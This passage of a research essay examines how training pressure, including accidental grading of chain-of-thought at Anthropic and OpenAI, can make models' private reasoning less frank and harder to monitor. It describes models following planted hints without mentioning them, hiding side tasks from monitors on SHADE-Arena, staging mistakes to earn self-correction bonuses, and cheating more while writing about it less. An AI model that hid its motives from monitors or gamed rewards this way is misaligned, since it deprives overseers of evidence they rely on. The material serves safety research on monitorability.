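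The same numbers could come from a worse situation. Suppose the code is equally good after either kind of reasoning, but doubtful reasoning leads the model to add caveats to its answer, and the grader marks caveats down. The gradient is still −0.1, so training makes the model less likely to write down a doubt without making it more likely to be right.

A model that has stopped considering midnight has become careless, but it isn't concealing anything. A model conceals information when the information still affects what it does but no longer appears in its reasoning. Carelessness therefore calls for a different test. Counting doubtful sentences before and after training can't tell the three cases apart. A developer would have to check whether the code improved on tests that weren't used in training, and whether the doubt still influenced the model's choices when its reasoning didn't mention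 it.

Redwood Research reports that experiments have found that rewarding only a model's output can also change its reasoning. Redwood thinks it very plausible that this effect matters more for monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning it reviewed.

### When a grader reads the critique

In a revision loop, the reward can affect the reasoning through the critique. Suppose the model critiques its first draft in a visible message and then rewrites the function. A frank critique of the midnight bug leads to a good revision 80% of the time. A soft one, which praises the draft and mentions midnight in passing, does so 60% of the time. A good revision earns a reward of 1, but the grader also reads the critique and subtracts 0.3 for frank wording, perhaps because it learned from human raters who preferred a pleasant tone.

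- A frank critique earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on average.
- A soft critique earns 0.6.

If the model is equally likely at first to write a frank or a soft critique, the gradient on the logit for the frank one is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.025. Training therefore makes the soft critique more likely. As it does, the share of good revisions falls from 70% towards 60%, while the average reward rises from 0.55 towards 0.6.

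If the grader ignores the critique and scores only the revision, the gradient becomes 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.05. Training then favours the frank critique, and the share of good revisions climbs towards 80%. A penalty of 0.2 on frank critiques would cancel this effect, because frankness improves the revision by the same amount. Any smaller penalty slows the learning of frank critiques without reversing it.

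Now suppose the model also assesses the draft in a private scratchpad before it writes the critique, and that the revision succeeds 80% of the time if a frank account of the bug is available in either the scratchpad or the critique. The result then depends on whether the software keeps the scratchpad until the revision.

| Private view | Visible critique | Private view kept for the revision? | Good revisions | Average reward |
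|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Frank | Either | 80% | 0.5 |
| Frank | Soft | Yes | 80% | 0.8 |
| Frank | Soft | No | 60% | 0.6 |
| Soft | Soft | Either | 60% | 0.6 |

If the reasoning is kept, the best strategy is to reason frankly in private and then write a soft critique. Training would therefore make the scratchpad more candid and the visible critique less so. If the reasoning is deleted, a soft critique earns the same reward whether the private view behind it was frank or soft. The reward then no longer favours frank thinking at that step, and even a weak influence from the shared weights could determine which kind of thinking persists.

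The example is artificial because a real critique can be both polite and precise. A model that found such wording would avoid the penalty without losing the information. But the example shows that the effect of a graded critique on private reasoning can depend on the retention rule, which developers may well choose based on cost.

### Which text earns the reward

Researchers who train models to revise their own work have chosen to score very different things. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early and influential method. The model answered a problem, was told in a fixed prompt that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. A checker compared each final answer with the correct one or, for code, ran tests. No reward depended on how the model described its mistakes.

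Simply rewarding the second answer didn't teach the model to revise. Both answers improved, but the gap between them didn't grow, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. On the training problems, that strategy earns as much as real self-correction. Kumar and colleagues called this behaviour collapse, and dealt with it in two stages:

1. Training rewarded only the second answer, while a penalty kept the first answers close to those of the original model. This stopped the model from merging the two attempts into one.
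2. Training rewarded both answers and added a bonus to the second of α × (second reward − first reward), where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus is positive when the model repairs a wrong answer and negative when it spoils a right one.

On a set of competition maths problems, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. After training with SCoRe, it got 60.0% right on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. It changed a right answer to a wrong one on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8% before the training. When it was trained without the bonus, revising raised its score by 2.6 points rather than 4.4.

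The bonus could encourage a model to make a mistake on purpose and then fix it. If α = 2 and the model is credited with the sum of its rewards, two right answers earn 1 + 1 = 2, but a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Kumar and colleagues' results show no sign of this, since first answers became more accurate, and other parts of the training may have prevented it. Still, a reward based only on final answers can create an incentive to stage the whole process of self-correction.

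*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method. It trains a model to solve a batch of maths problems, then to review and improve its solutions. The reward at both steps is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The review instruction doesn't indicate whether the first solution was right, and the model gets no reward for following the structure the instruction suggests. On problems from a hard American competition, a small Qwen model trained this way solved 44.1% before revision and 60.4% after it, counting a problem as solved if at least one of four tries was right. With ordinary GRPO training, the figures were 39.1% and 48.9%. Revision mostly repaired wrong solutions early in training and mostly preserved right ones later.

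In a system like this, the review is like private reasoning under the ideal policy. No grader scores its wording, but the reasoning term still applies to it because some reviews lead to right answers more often than others.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains models to write code that reproduces a chart. It first updates only the second attempt, then trains both together, with an optional bonus for improvement. *ReCrit* (2026) scores how a model's answer to a scientific question changes after the model reads feedback that may support the answer, oppose it or be neutral. It scores a model that dropped a right answer under criticism differently from one that never knew the answer, while a reward on the final answer alone can't distinguish the two.

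Training can also reward the critique itself without grading its tone. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to help another agent detect sarcasm in posts that combine text and images. The critic earns +1 if the agent goes from a wrong answer to the right one after reading the critique, −1 if the agent changes its answer and ends up wrong, and 0 otherwise. It also earns reward for valid formatting and for scoring the draft accurately. In the calendar example, the reward based on the agent's answer would favour the frank critique, since frankness produces more repairs. That reward affects the critique's wording only through the critique's effect on the reader, much as an outcome reward affects private reasoning.

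DeepSeek's proof-writing model goes further and has a grader read the model's criticism of its own work. The reason, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain, was that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. Their training prompt asks for a proof followed by a written self-evaluation, which ends with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier, another language model, scores both parts. The reward is

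R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_self)

R_format checks the layout, and R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is the product of two numbers. The first is 1 minus the distance between the model's score for its proof and the verifier's. The second rates the self-evaluation, based on whether the problems it reports are real and justify its score. If the layout and this rating are perfect, the rewards are as follows.

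| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

For a given proof, the model always earns the most reward when its assessment agrees with the verifier's, so it gains nothing by calling a proof good when the verifier rates it as bad. The grader reads the critique here, but unlike the grader in the calendar example, it rewards frankness. The method seems to have worked. When the model wrote several proofs and picked the one it had scored highest, the verifier rated that proof well above the average. With a large amount of computation, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

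However, a model gains by reporting a flaw only when the verifier can recognise it. Suppose a proof has a real flaw that the verifier misses, so the proof scores 1. A model that overlooks or ignores the flaw gets a reward of 1.00. The better critic, which reports the flaw and scores the proof 0.5, gets at most 0.88, and as little as 0.76 if the verifier rejects the reported flaw as imaginary. Shao, Luo and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. They did find a related weakness in the verifier, which early in training could get the full reward by giving the right score for invented reasons. Rewarding it for reporting real problems raised the rated quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96.

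The formula scores only the final response, but the researchers also wanted it to change the private reasoning that comes first. They write that a good way for the model to earn a high reward is to find and fix as many problems as possible before it finishes the response. This pressure on the reasoning is deliberate but indirect, and it is welcome insofar as it makes the model check its work. On hard problems, the software also gives the model its previous proof and self-evaluation with a prompt to write a better version, so the graded self-evaluation becomes the starting point for the next round of private reasoning.

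Other methods reward text within the reasoning. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model alternates between reasoning steps and critiques of those steps. It earns reward for a right answer, for a final critique that judges the answer correctly, and for following each step with a properly formatted critique. *R2-Write* (2026) trains models to write essays and other open-ended text. Another model extracts passages from the thinking that identify a problem and propose a fix, and the reward depends partly on whether the final text carries out the fix. This reward is given only when a judge also rates the final text well, so that neat reflections can't make up for bad writing. Both methods apply direct optimization pressure to the reasoning, which the policy of ungraded reasoning is meant to rule out. This has some appeal because a model that follows its own plans should be easier to predict,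 but the reward also encourages it to fill its thinking with the kind of reflection that scores well.

A few methods lie between these and ordinary outcome rewards. Zhou and colleagues have the model write only the reasoning. They then add the correct answer from the dataset and use the probability that the model gives to that answer as the reward. If only one answer is correct, this probability equals Q(r), so the method computes directly what ordinary training estimates from samples. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar reward, based on the probability of each token in the reference answer. These rewards depend on the reasoning only through how much it helps the model reach the answer, and no judge assesses how it sounds.

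Zhou and colleagues also explain how training on answers could weaken the link between reasoning and output. Suppose the model reasons its way to 7 apples when the right answer is 6. Some related methods train the model to write 6 anyway, which Zhou and colleagues suspect reinforces a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. Their own method gives less weight to the right answer when it is unlikely to follow from the reasoning. If they are right, the mismatch is a problem for monitoring, because a monitor can predict little from the scratchpad of a model that gives good answers after irrelevant reasoning.

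### A model that keeps its channels apart

The main reply to these worries is that indirect pressure should weaken as models learn to distinguish their reasoning from their output. A small model may treat its scratchpad and answer as one long response, in which case what it learns about the answer will carry over to the scratchpad. A more capable model may represent them as different kinds of text with different rules. The weight changes that improve its outputs would then have little in common with those that affect its reasoning, and the dot product in the formula for shared weights would be close to zero. Researchers could test this by repeating the same training on models of different sizes, or by telling the model that the penalty applies only to its answer and checking whether less of the effect carries over to its reasoning.

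Separation can reduce the reasoning term too. Suppose a model trained with the grader that dislikes caveats learns to doubt in private and still write an assured answer. The grader now accepts 80% of outputs after either kind of reasoning, so the gradient is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0. The doubts stay in the scratchpad, where a monitor can read them, but the user is worse off because the answer no longer mentions the risk. Strict separation therefore protects the evidence by letting the output become less honest than the reasoning, which is a good reason to have a monitor read both.

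No degree of separation removes the reasoning term altogether. Even if one network wrote the reasoning and another wrote the answer, as some have proposed, a reward that trained both would still reinforce whatever reasoning led to accepted answers. This is harmless as long as the grader rewards good work, but if it overrates some bad answers, training will also reinforce the reasoning that produces them.

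Self-revision makes the distinction between private reasoning and public output harder to learn, because a model's critique of its own draft is both output and working material. If the model has learned to polish its output and think freely in its reasoning, it isn't obvious which habit it should apply to the critique. It could also learn a third set of rules for notes and reviews, with unknown effects on the scratchpad. We would need to measure how sharply current models separate reasoning from output.

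### Habit and need

The effect of indirect pressure also depends on why a thought is in the scratchpad. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity, when a model can't do a task without thinking out loud, from propensity, when it tends to think out loud even though it doesn't have to.

Rewarding the output protects reasoning that the model needs. Suppose that writing out a step tends to make the final answer sound hesitant, which lowers the reward by 0.05. If the model completes a task 90% of the time with the step and 30% without it, the average reward is 0.85 with the step and 0.3 without it, so training keeps the step. If the model completes the task 90% of the time either way, the average reward is 0.85 with the step and 0.9 without it. Training then slowly removes the step, even though omitting it raises the reward only slightly.

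In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested both halves of this distinction on eleven models from six families. They repeated an experiment that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) had run only on Gemini models. Each model answered difficult science questions with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. A simple hint gave the answer outright, and a complex one required a calculation. The researchers used only questions the model could often answer correctly without a hint, since a model might take any hint on a question it couldn't answer.

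All eleven models chose a wrong answer more often when a simple hint pointed to it, and their reasoning often didn't mention the hint. When the hints were complex, most models followed them without mentioning them at close to the rate at which they chose the same answers without a hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but its reasoning almost always disclosed them. These results fit the idea that a model has to write out a calculation that it can't do internally. They don't rule out the simpler explanation that models are less willing to follow a hint once they have to work it out explicitly.

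Dhoot and colleagues then measured need directly, as

need = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately

for decoding five kinds of complex hint at three levels of difficulty. Need varied greatly between models. On hints that required multiplying large numbers, it was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 and between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a task which forces one model to write out its reasoning will force another to do so, and a stronger successor may be able to do in its head what the current model has to write.

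Models mostly kept mentioning hints even where they could decode them silently. For every combination of model and kind of hint, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it stayed at or below 30%, including where models had little need to decode the hint in writing. Much of what a monitor could read in these experiments was written out of habit. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has strengthened the habit, but they describe it as "chosen rather than forced" and warn that optimization against a monitor could remove it.

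One experiment used simple hints and public snapshots of the open model OLMo-3 to find when in training the model's openness about following hints changes. After learning from example responses, the model followed hints most often and was most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noticed the conflict with the hint, and wrote that it was giving in. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between pairs of responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it was more likely to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced hint-following further without restoring the openness. The experiment covered one family of models and didn't separate pressure on the answers from pressure on the reasoning text, so it can't show which of them made the model less open.

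A hard task forces the model to write down its calculation but not its motive, so the need to write helps a monitor less than it may seem to. Korbak and colleagues note that the reasoning on a hard task can look benign while the incriminating part stays unwritten. For example, an agent might have to write out how overlapping bookings merge without having to write that it chose a method because the tests won't catch its flaws.

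Even when a model in a revision loop needs to reason through a problem in writing, it may not use the private scratchpad, since a draft, a critique or a notes file can hold the reasoning just as well. If a grader scores those texts for tone, some of the reasoning may move into the scratchpad. But if the software deletes the scratchpad between turns, the model may put some of its reasoning in text that a grader can reward.

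## What happened when graders saw the reasoning of released models?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep graders from reading models' private reasoning, but both have disclosed that graders read the reasoning of models they later released. Rewarding the output can change private reasoning even when no grader reads it. Keeping the reasoning from graders should be easier than preventing that effect, since the software only has to remove the text between two markers before it passes a response on.

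### The errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). The affected episodes all came from using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and technology problems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

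Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases. A separate, earlier error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks even this could have affected the model's behaviour, because the last part of training can be particularly influential.

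The third case, Opus 4, seems to have come from internal confusion at Anthropic about whether it wanted to keep oversight away from the chain of thought, rather than from a bug. Anthropic (2025) disclosed the exposure in a pilot risk report on the model, which METR independently assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Redwood credits both organisations with clearing up the confusion.

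The policy was explicit by December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. With the later models, Anthropic therefore failed to follow a policy it had already stated.

Redwood suspects the errors happened because many groups probably build training tasks in parallel, any of them can pass the wrong text to a grader, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours of work. It also points out that Anthropic's risk report relies little on reading the model's reasoning, so protecting that reasoning wasn't a top priority, and that Anthropic probably takes more care over the measures its safety case depends on. Anthropic concluded that the errors it had found in its processes posed no significant safety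 risk with this model, but that more capable models would require more rigour.

### Did the graders respond to what they read?

A grader that can read a model's reasoning puts pressure on that reasoning only if the scores depend on what it contains. For example, a grading program might receive the full record of an office task but check only whether the spreadsheet has the right numbers. A frank plan and a bland one would then earn the same reward if they led to the same spreadsheet.

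In the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, readers disagreed about whether this was the situation at Anthropic. One argued that the reward on such tasks would depend only on whether the model had completed them, so the mistake was sloppy but harmless. Another replied that a language model grader might well have a scoring guide that covers conduct as well as results. This reader argued that even a grader told to consider only the result would naturally mark down a response that announced a plan to cheat.

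The risk update at least partly supports the second reader. The reward code that received the reasoning sometimes included preference models. A preference model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses and scores a new response by how well it would compare, so tone can easily affect its scores. Anthropic accepts that the error would have applied some supervision to the chain of thought. The amount depends on how many of the affected episodes used a preference model and how strongly the reasoning influenced its scores.

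Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considered it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep a secret or to reason without writing things down, and its tests of these abilities gave mixed results. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, while earlier models had almost never succeeded. On a second test of the same kind, it did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over a long conversation. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the error, because Opus 4.6 had it too.

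Later models offer a slightly better comparison. According to the same discussion, the error affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. One reader noted that this drop had no significant effect on SHADE-Arena or a set of monitorability tests, although Opus 4.8 had less control over its reasoning than any Claude model had for some time. One would hope to see reduced control after less grading, but the two models differ in many other ways.

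Comparing tasks within one model would be cleaner. A commenter on the Redwood Research post wondered whether models would control their reasoning differently on coding tasks, which the error didn't affect, than on the three kinds of task it did. A clear difference would suggest that the grading had affected their reasoning, especially if models from before the error didn't show it. Even without a difference, the error might have had an effect, since a habit learned on office tasks may spread to coding.

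Anthropic also replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This is good evidence that it wasn't using its wording as a hidden code, at least in maths. But the test wouldn't detect whether a grader had taught the model to leave some thoughts out, because a paraphrase contains only the thoughts the model wrote down.

### OpenAI's scan of its past training

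Redwood Research's post on the Claude errors praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. OpenAI later checked its past training runs with an automated system it had built to detect when training grades the chain of thought, and found that it had made similar mistakes. Redwood, which read a draft of OpenAI's disclosure and asked for changes, describes what OpenAI found and how it tested for damage.

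The graders that caused the problem were language models. They scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete records of one attempt at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant.

OpenAI first tested whether access to the reasoning had changed the scores. It compared a grader that could read the chain of thought with one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. In this test, showing the grader the reasoning had no more measurable effect on its scores than slightly rewording its prompt.

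The second test used an overall monitorability score that OpenAI had developed earlier. This score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no effect on the score.

### Why a small effect could go unnoticed

Redwood agrees that the results rule out a large, obvious change in the graders' scores from access to the reasoning. Such a change was plausible before the tests. The results don't rule out a change that was too small for the first test to detect and too narrow for the second.

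The first test has limited precision. Redwood suggests that two graders with slightly different prompts might plausibly disagree about 3% of responses. If so, the comparison couldn't have detected a grader whose scores depended on the reasoning in another 1% of cases. Redwood then estimates how much training such a grader could have influenced:

1% of scores × 1.5% of trajectories × 10 trillion tokens = 1.5 billion tokens

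OpenAI keeps the size of the whole training run secret for commercial reasons, so ten trillion is a guess. Redwood thinks even this tiny fraction of the run plausibly involved more reinforcement learning than almost all the published experiments on how quickly training damages monitorability.

The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that whenever the reasoning changed a score, the score went from the maximum to the minimum, and that the 1.5% applies to all of the reinforcement learning rather than to one stage. It also assumes that weak pressure adds up proportionally, so that pressure at one ten-thousandth of full strength over a million trajectories has the same effect as full pressure over a hundred. The simplest policy gradient training should behave this way when its steps are small. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this last assumption, but says that the teams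 who run this training probably know much more.

A small effect might still show up in the monitorability score, depending on which reasoning the grader penalised. The table compares three hypothetical graders, the last two of which come from Redwood.

| How the reasoning affects the grader | Would the comparison of scores detect it? | Would the monitorability score detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| It often marks down frank reasoning. | Yes | Probably |
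| It mostly ignores the reasoning, but 1% of the time the reasoning moves the score by one point out of ten. | No | Probably, if the damage became dangerous |
| It marks down only statements that the model wants power, which appear in 0.1% of the trajectories it scores. | No | No |

Redwood worries most about the third of these graders. In this scenario, the model would learn during training not to mention its goals, while the rest of its reasoning stayed as informative as before. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or about 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. People or monitoring software at OpenAI may have checked enough of the trajectories to notice any statements about such goals.

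The mathematics also gives a reason to doubt the third scenario. In the calendar example, the gradient scaled with p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the reasoning in question. That factor was 0.25 for the doubtful reasoning, but it is only about 0.001 for a remark with a probability of 0.1%, because the model rarely writes the remark and training has few chances to penalise it. With a penalty of 1 and steps of size 1, halving a habit's frequency takes about 5 steps if it appears in half of trajectories and about 1,000 if it appears in 0.1% of them, even if the grader scores every trajectory.

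A real model doesn't have a separate logit for each topic, so this could underestimate the danger. If the grader also marked down more common remarks, such as admissions of taking a shortcut, the model might learn to hide its thoughts more generally, including the rarer and more serious ones. But a change that broad is more likely to show up in the monitorability score.

OpenAI supported its two tests with experiments in which it deliberately graded the chain of thought. Training this way, in various amounts, did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but expects training to change different properties at different speeds. It asked for similar experiments on rare mentions of bad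 intentions.

Redwood concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. This figure is a judgement, and it depends partly on what developers use the reasoning for. Even if the third scenario happened, Redwood thinks the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a damaging action while the model was planning it, but OpenAI would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals. Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the grading suppressed such evidence at 3%.

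The conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood finds the case very reasonable if one assumes the undisclosed facts support it, and somewhat weaker if one ignores every claim OpenAI made without giving evidence. Redwood says the case is not convincing at all to a reader who suspects that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people.

By the same logic, the errors at Anthropic give more reason for concern. They let graders see the reasoning in about five times as large a share of Mythos Preview's episodes, some of the graders were preference models, and Anthropic said it didn't know how much the reasoning had changed.

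### Reasoning habits passed from model to model

Once a developer has fixed such an error, its effects can continue, because developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. This is the third route by which pressure can reach private reasoning, and it works in four steps:

1. An earlier model attempts many tasks, writing out its reasoning and its answers.
2. The developer selects some of the transcripts, often with automatic filters.
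3. The new model learns to predict these transcripts token by token, including the reasoning. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
4. Reinforcement learning then starts from the habits that the new model has copied.

In the third step, no grader scores the new model's reasoning. An audit of the new model's graders would therefore find nothing wrong, even if an earlier model had learned its way of reasoning under a grader that could read that reasoning.

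Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview got its initial behaviour from transcripts of earlier Claude models, whose own training had begun with transcripts from still older ones. This line of models goes back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. In some cases, the filters that selected the transcripts could also read the chain of thought. Anthropic lists this, along with the technical error, as an exception to its practice of not training against the reasoning. Redwood Research says that OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of their predecessors.

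A filter can make inheritance much stronger. Suppose 10% of a model's transcripts contain a certain kind of frank remark, and a filter removes half of those transcripts and none of the others. Of every 100 transcripts, 95 remain, and 5 of them (5.3%) contain the remark. If the next model reproduces this frequency and each later round uses the same filter, the share falls to 2.7% in the following model and 1.4% in the one after that, because each round halves the odds of the remark. Without the filter, perfect imitation would keep the share at 10%.

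Real training won't follow these numbers. The filters may target something unrelated to candour, such as garbled text, and reinforcement learning may restore remarks that help the model do its tasks. But remarks about a model's motives often don't help with those tasks, so reinforcement learning may do little to restore them.

It is uncertain how much inheritance matters in practice. A commenter on Redwood's review suggested that imitating transcripts could teach a model to write presentable reasoning, even if the transcripts came from a candid model. The commenter thought that omitting such transcripts might be no better, since a model that had never seen examples of private reasoning might write its scratchpad in the style of ordinary answers. The commenter guessed that imitation doesn't matter much if it comes before reinforcement learning and doesn't instil bad behaviour more broadly.

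Wang, Pachocki and colleagues' result on CoT controllability is some evidence that text from other models has an effect. Such text is in common use, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 lists synthetic data from other models among the model's training material. But a model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily hide anything in it. The *System Card* describes Opus 4.8's written reasoning as a good reflection of what the model then does. It also reports that the model sometimes reasons in its scratchpad about how its outputs will be graded, so the model hasn't learned to keep all such thoughts out of it.

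### Thinking in the output

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that accidental grading isn't the main problem with Claude's reasoning. In an appendix to Redwood's post on Anthropic's errors, Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do. Greenblatt attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but mainly to a part of it other than the accidental grading. Greenblatt thinks Claude doesn't sharply distinguish the thinking channel from the output and sometimes reasons in the output, which graders are supposed to read.

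Suppose a model working on the calendar function tells the user in a progress message that it isn't sure about midnight and could write a special case for the tests. A grader will probably mark the message down, as a developer would want. If the model doesn't keep its reasoning separate from its output, such sentences then become rarer in its scratchpad too. This indirect pressure can occur without any software error.

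Greenblatt suggests a second possible cause. The transcripts used to start a new model may include cases where the earlier model clearly did some reasoning without writing it down, and the new model could learn to do the same across many tasks. Greenblatt thinks both causes mostly affect what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to, and do little to help it solve hard problems without writing.

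Anthropic confirms part of this account. It reports that Mythos Preview's messages to users occasionally contain text resembling its private thinking. Anthropic says optimizing those messages may also make the private thinking more user-friendly and make the model less likely to mention a secret in it. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens or how large the effect is, so the claim that this effect matters more than the accidental grading remains a guess.

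Greenblatt seems to have adopted this view gradually. A participant in the discussion under *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* had argued for some time that Claude's reasoning was clearly under significant optimization pressure, and recalls that Greenblatt at first disagreed. The discussion was about whether a model's reasoning drifts away from ordinary language unless something prevents it. Some participants had cited Claude's readable English as evidence that it doesn't. If graders or inherited transcripts had been shaping Claude's reasoning all along, its readability would be poor evidence of how models reason without that influence.

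Readable reasoning doesn't prove pressure either, since a model may have started from clear examples and training may not have pushed it away from them. Greenblatt's comparison with OpenAI has a similar weakness, because the two companies' models differ in their starting data, training tasks and probably much else. Anthropic could test Greenblatt's guess by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and discarding every episode in which the model thinks in its output for only one of them. If he is right, the scratchpad of the copy that kept those episodes should become less frank.

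### Channels without labels

The text that graders read by mistake in these cases was labeled. A policy barred graders from receiving it, and a simple program could have removed it. Two leading developers still let it through, one of them for several models in a row.

Self-revision produces text without such a label. A grader may have good reason to read progress messages, critiques or notes files, since a developer who wants an agent to report its mistakes honestly has to look at the reports. But these texts can also contain the agent's reasoning, as a compaction summary does. A program that removes thinking blocks leaves such a summary in place, so the grader can see much of the private reasoning even when the software works as intended.

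OpenAI's scanning system looks for training that grades the chain of thought. To protect reasoning in a revision loop, a developer would first have to decide which other texts count as reasoning, and that could vary by task. A bug list in a notes file might be part of the product in one project and a private working document in another. Redwood expects mistakes like these to become more common as developers hand more of their own work to AI systems, which mostly try to do well at work that someone might check.

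Revision can also make it more damaging for a grader to see a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that repeated rewriting weakened one of its training monitors much more than a single rewrite did, although it doesn't train its models against that monitor.

The effects measured so far are mild. Graders read the reasoning in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, and its monitorability score barely changed. This suggests that an occasional leak of private reasoning into graded text doesn't ruin a scratchpad's usefulness for monitoring. The result is much weaker evidence about what happens when a developer trains a model to revise its work and grades the tone of its critiques, because that grader would read some of the model's working in every episode.

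## How distinct are reasoning and output in current models?

If a model treats its scratchpad and its answer as different kinds of text, it should respond differently when asked to change the wording of each. Researchers have tested this by giving models instructions about their scratchpads, such as to avoid a certain word, and counting how often they comply. In early 2026, most of the models tested nearly always failed to comply. By September, at least one leading model complied more than half the time.

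### Instructions about the reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced a test called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought. The problems include difficult science questions and repairs to real software. The model might have to reason only in lowercase, avoid a keyword that would naturally come up in the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The score, called controllability, is the share of responses whose reasoning follows the instruction.

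The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4% at following instructions about their reasoning. They were much better at following the same kind of instructions about their visible output. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference.

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a calendar function and forbids the word "midnight". The model can easily write "12 a.m." in its answer, but it will probably write "midnight" in its scratchpad within a few lines, perhaps next to a reminder to avoid it. Training rewards answers that meet the user's specification, but when developers choose not to grade reasoning, it never rewards the scratchpad's wording. This fits the idea that models learn separate habits for the scratchpad and the answer.

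Among open-weight models, larger ones had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the gains shrank as size increased. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, which is reassuring because OpenAI had earlier found longer reasoning easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning also reduced control. In OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model trained on maths, the control score fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

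OpenAI also tried to raise the scores. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning helped slightly. An automated search for better prompts helped with the instructions used in the search, but much less with new ones, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

CoT-Control is a stand-in for OpenAI's ideal test, which would study models that had developed bad goals of their own and had a reason to hide them, but would be much harder to build. A user's instruction may not bring out the same ability as a motive would, and a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase might still be able to leave a topic out of it.

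The test also measures deliberate control, but indirect pressure can change a model's reasoning without it. In the earlier calendar example, the model stopped writing down its doubts without deliberately hiding them, and it could have scored zero on CoT-Control throughout. A low score therefore shows that the model follows instructions differently in its reasoning and its output, but not that rewards on the output leave its reasoning unchanged.

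*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from Google DeepMind's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The analysis covers a small training run, not part of any released model, in which rewards put direct pressure on the reasoning. Features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions, while words about cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

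In a comparable run that rewarded only the output, without access to the reasoning, the model kept writing about cheating in its reasoning at roughly the same rate. The boundary between reasoning and output therefore seems to have held for this part of the reasoning. But this was one small comparison, and the quoted analysis doesn't mention critiques or notes that the model reread.

### How little training it takes

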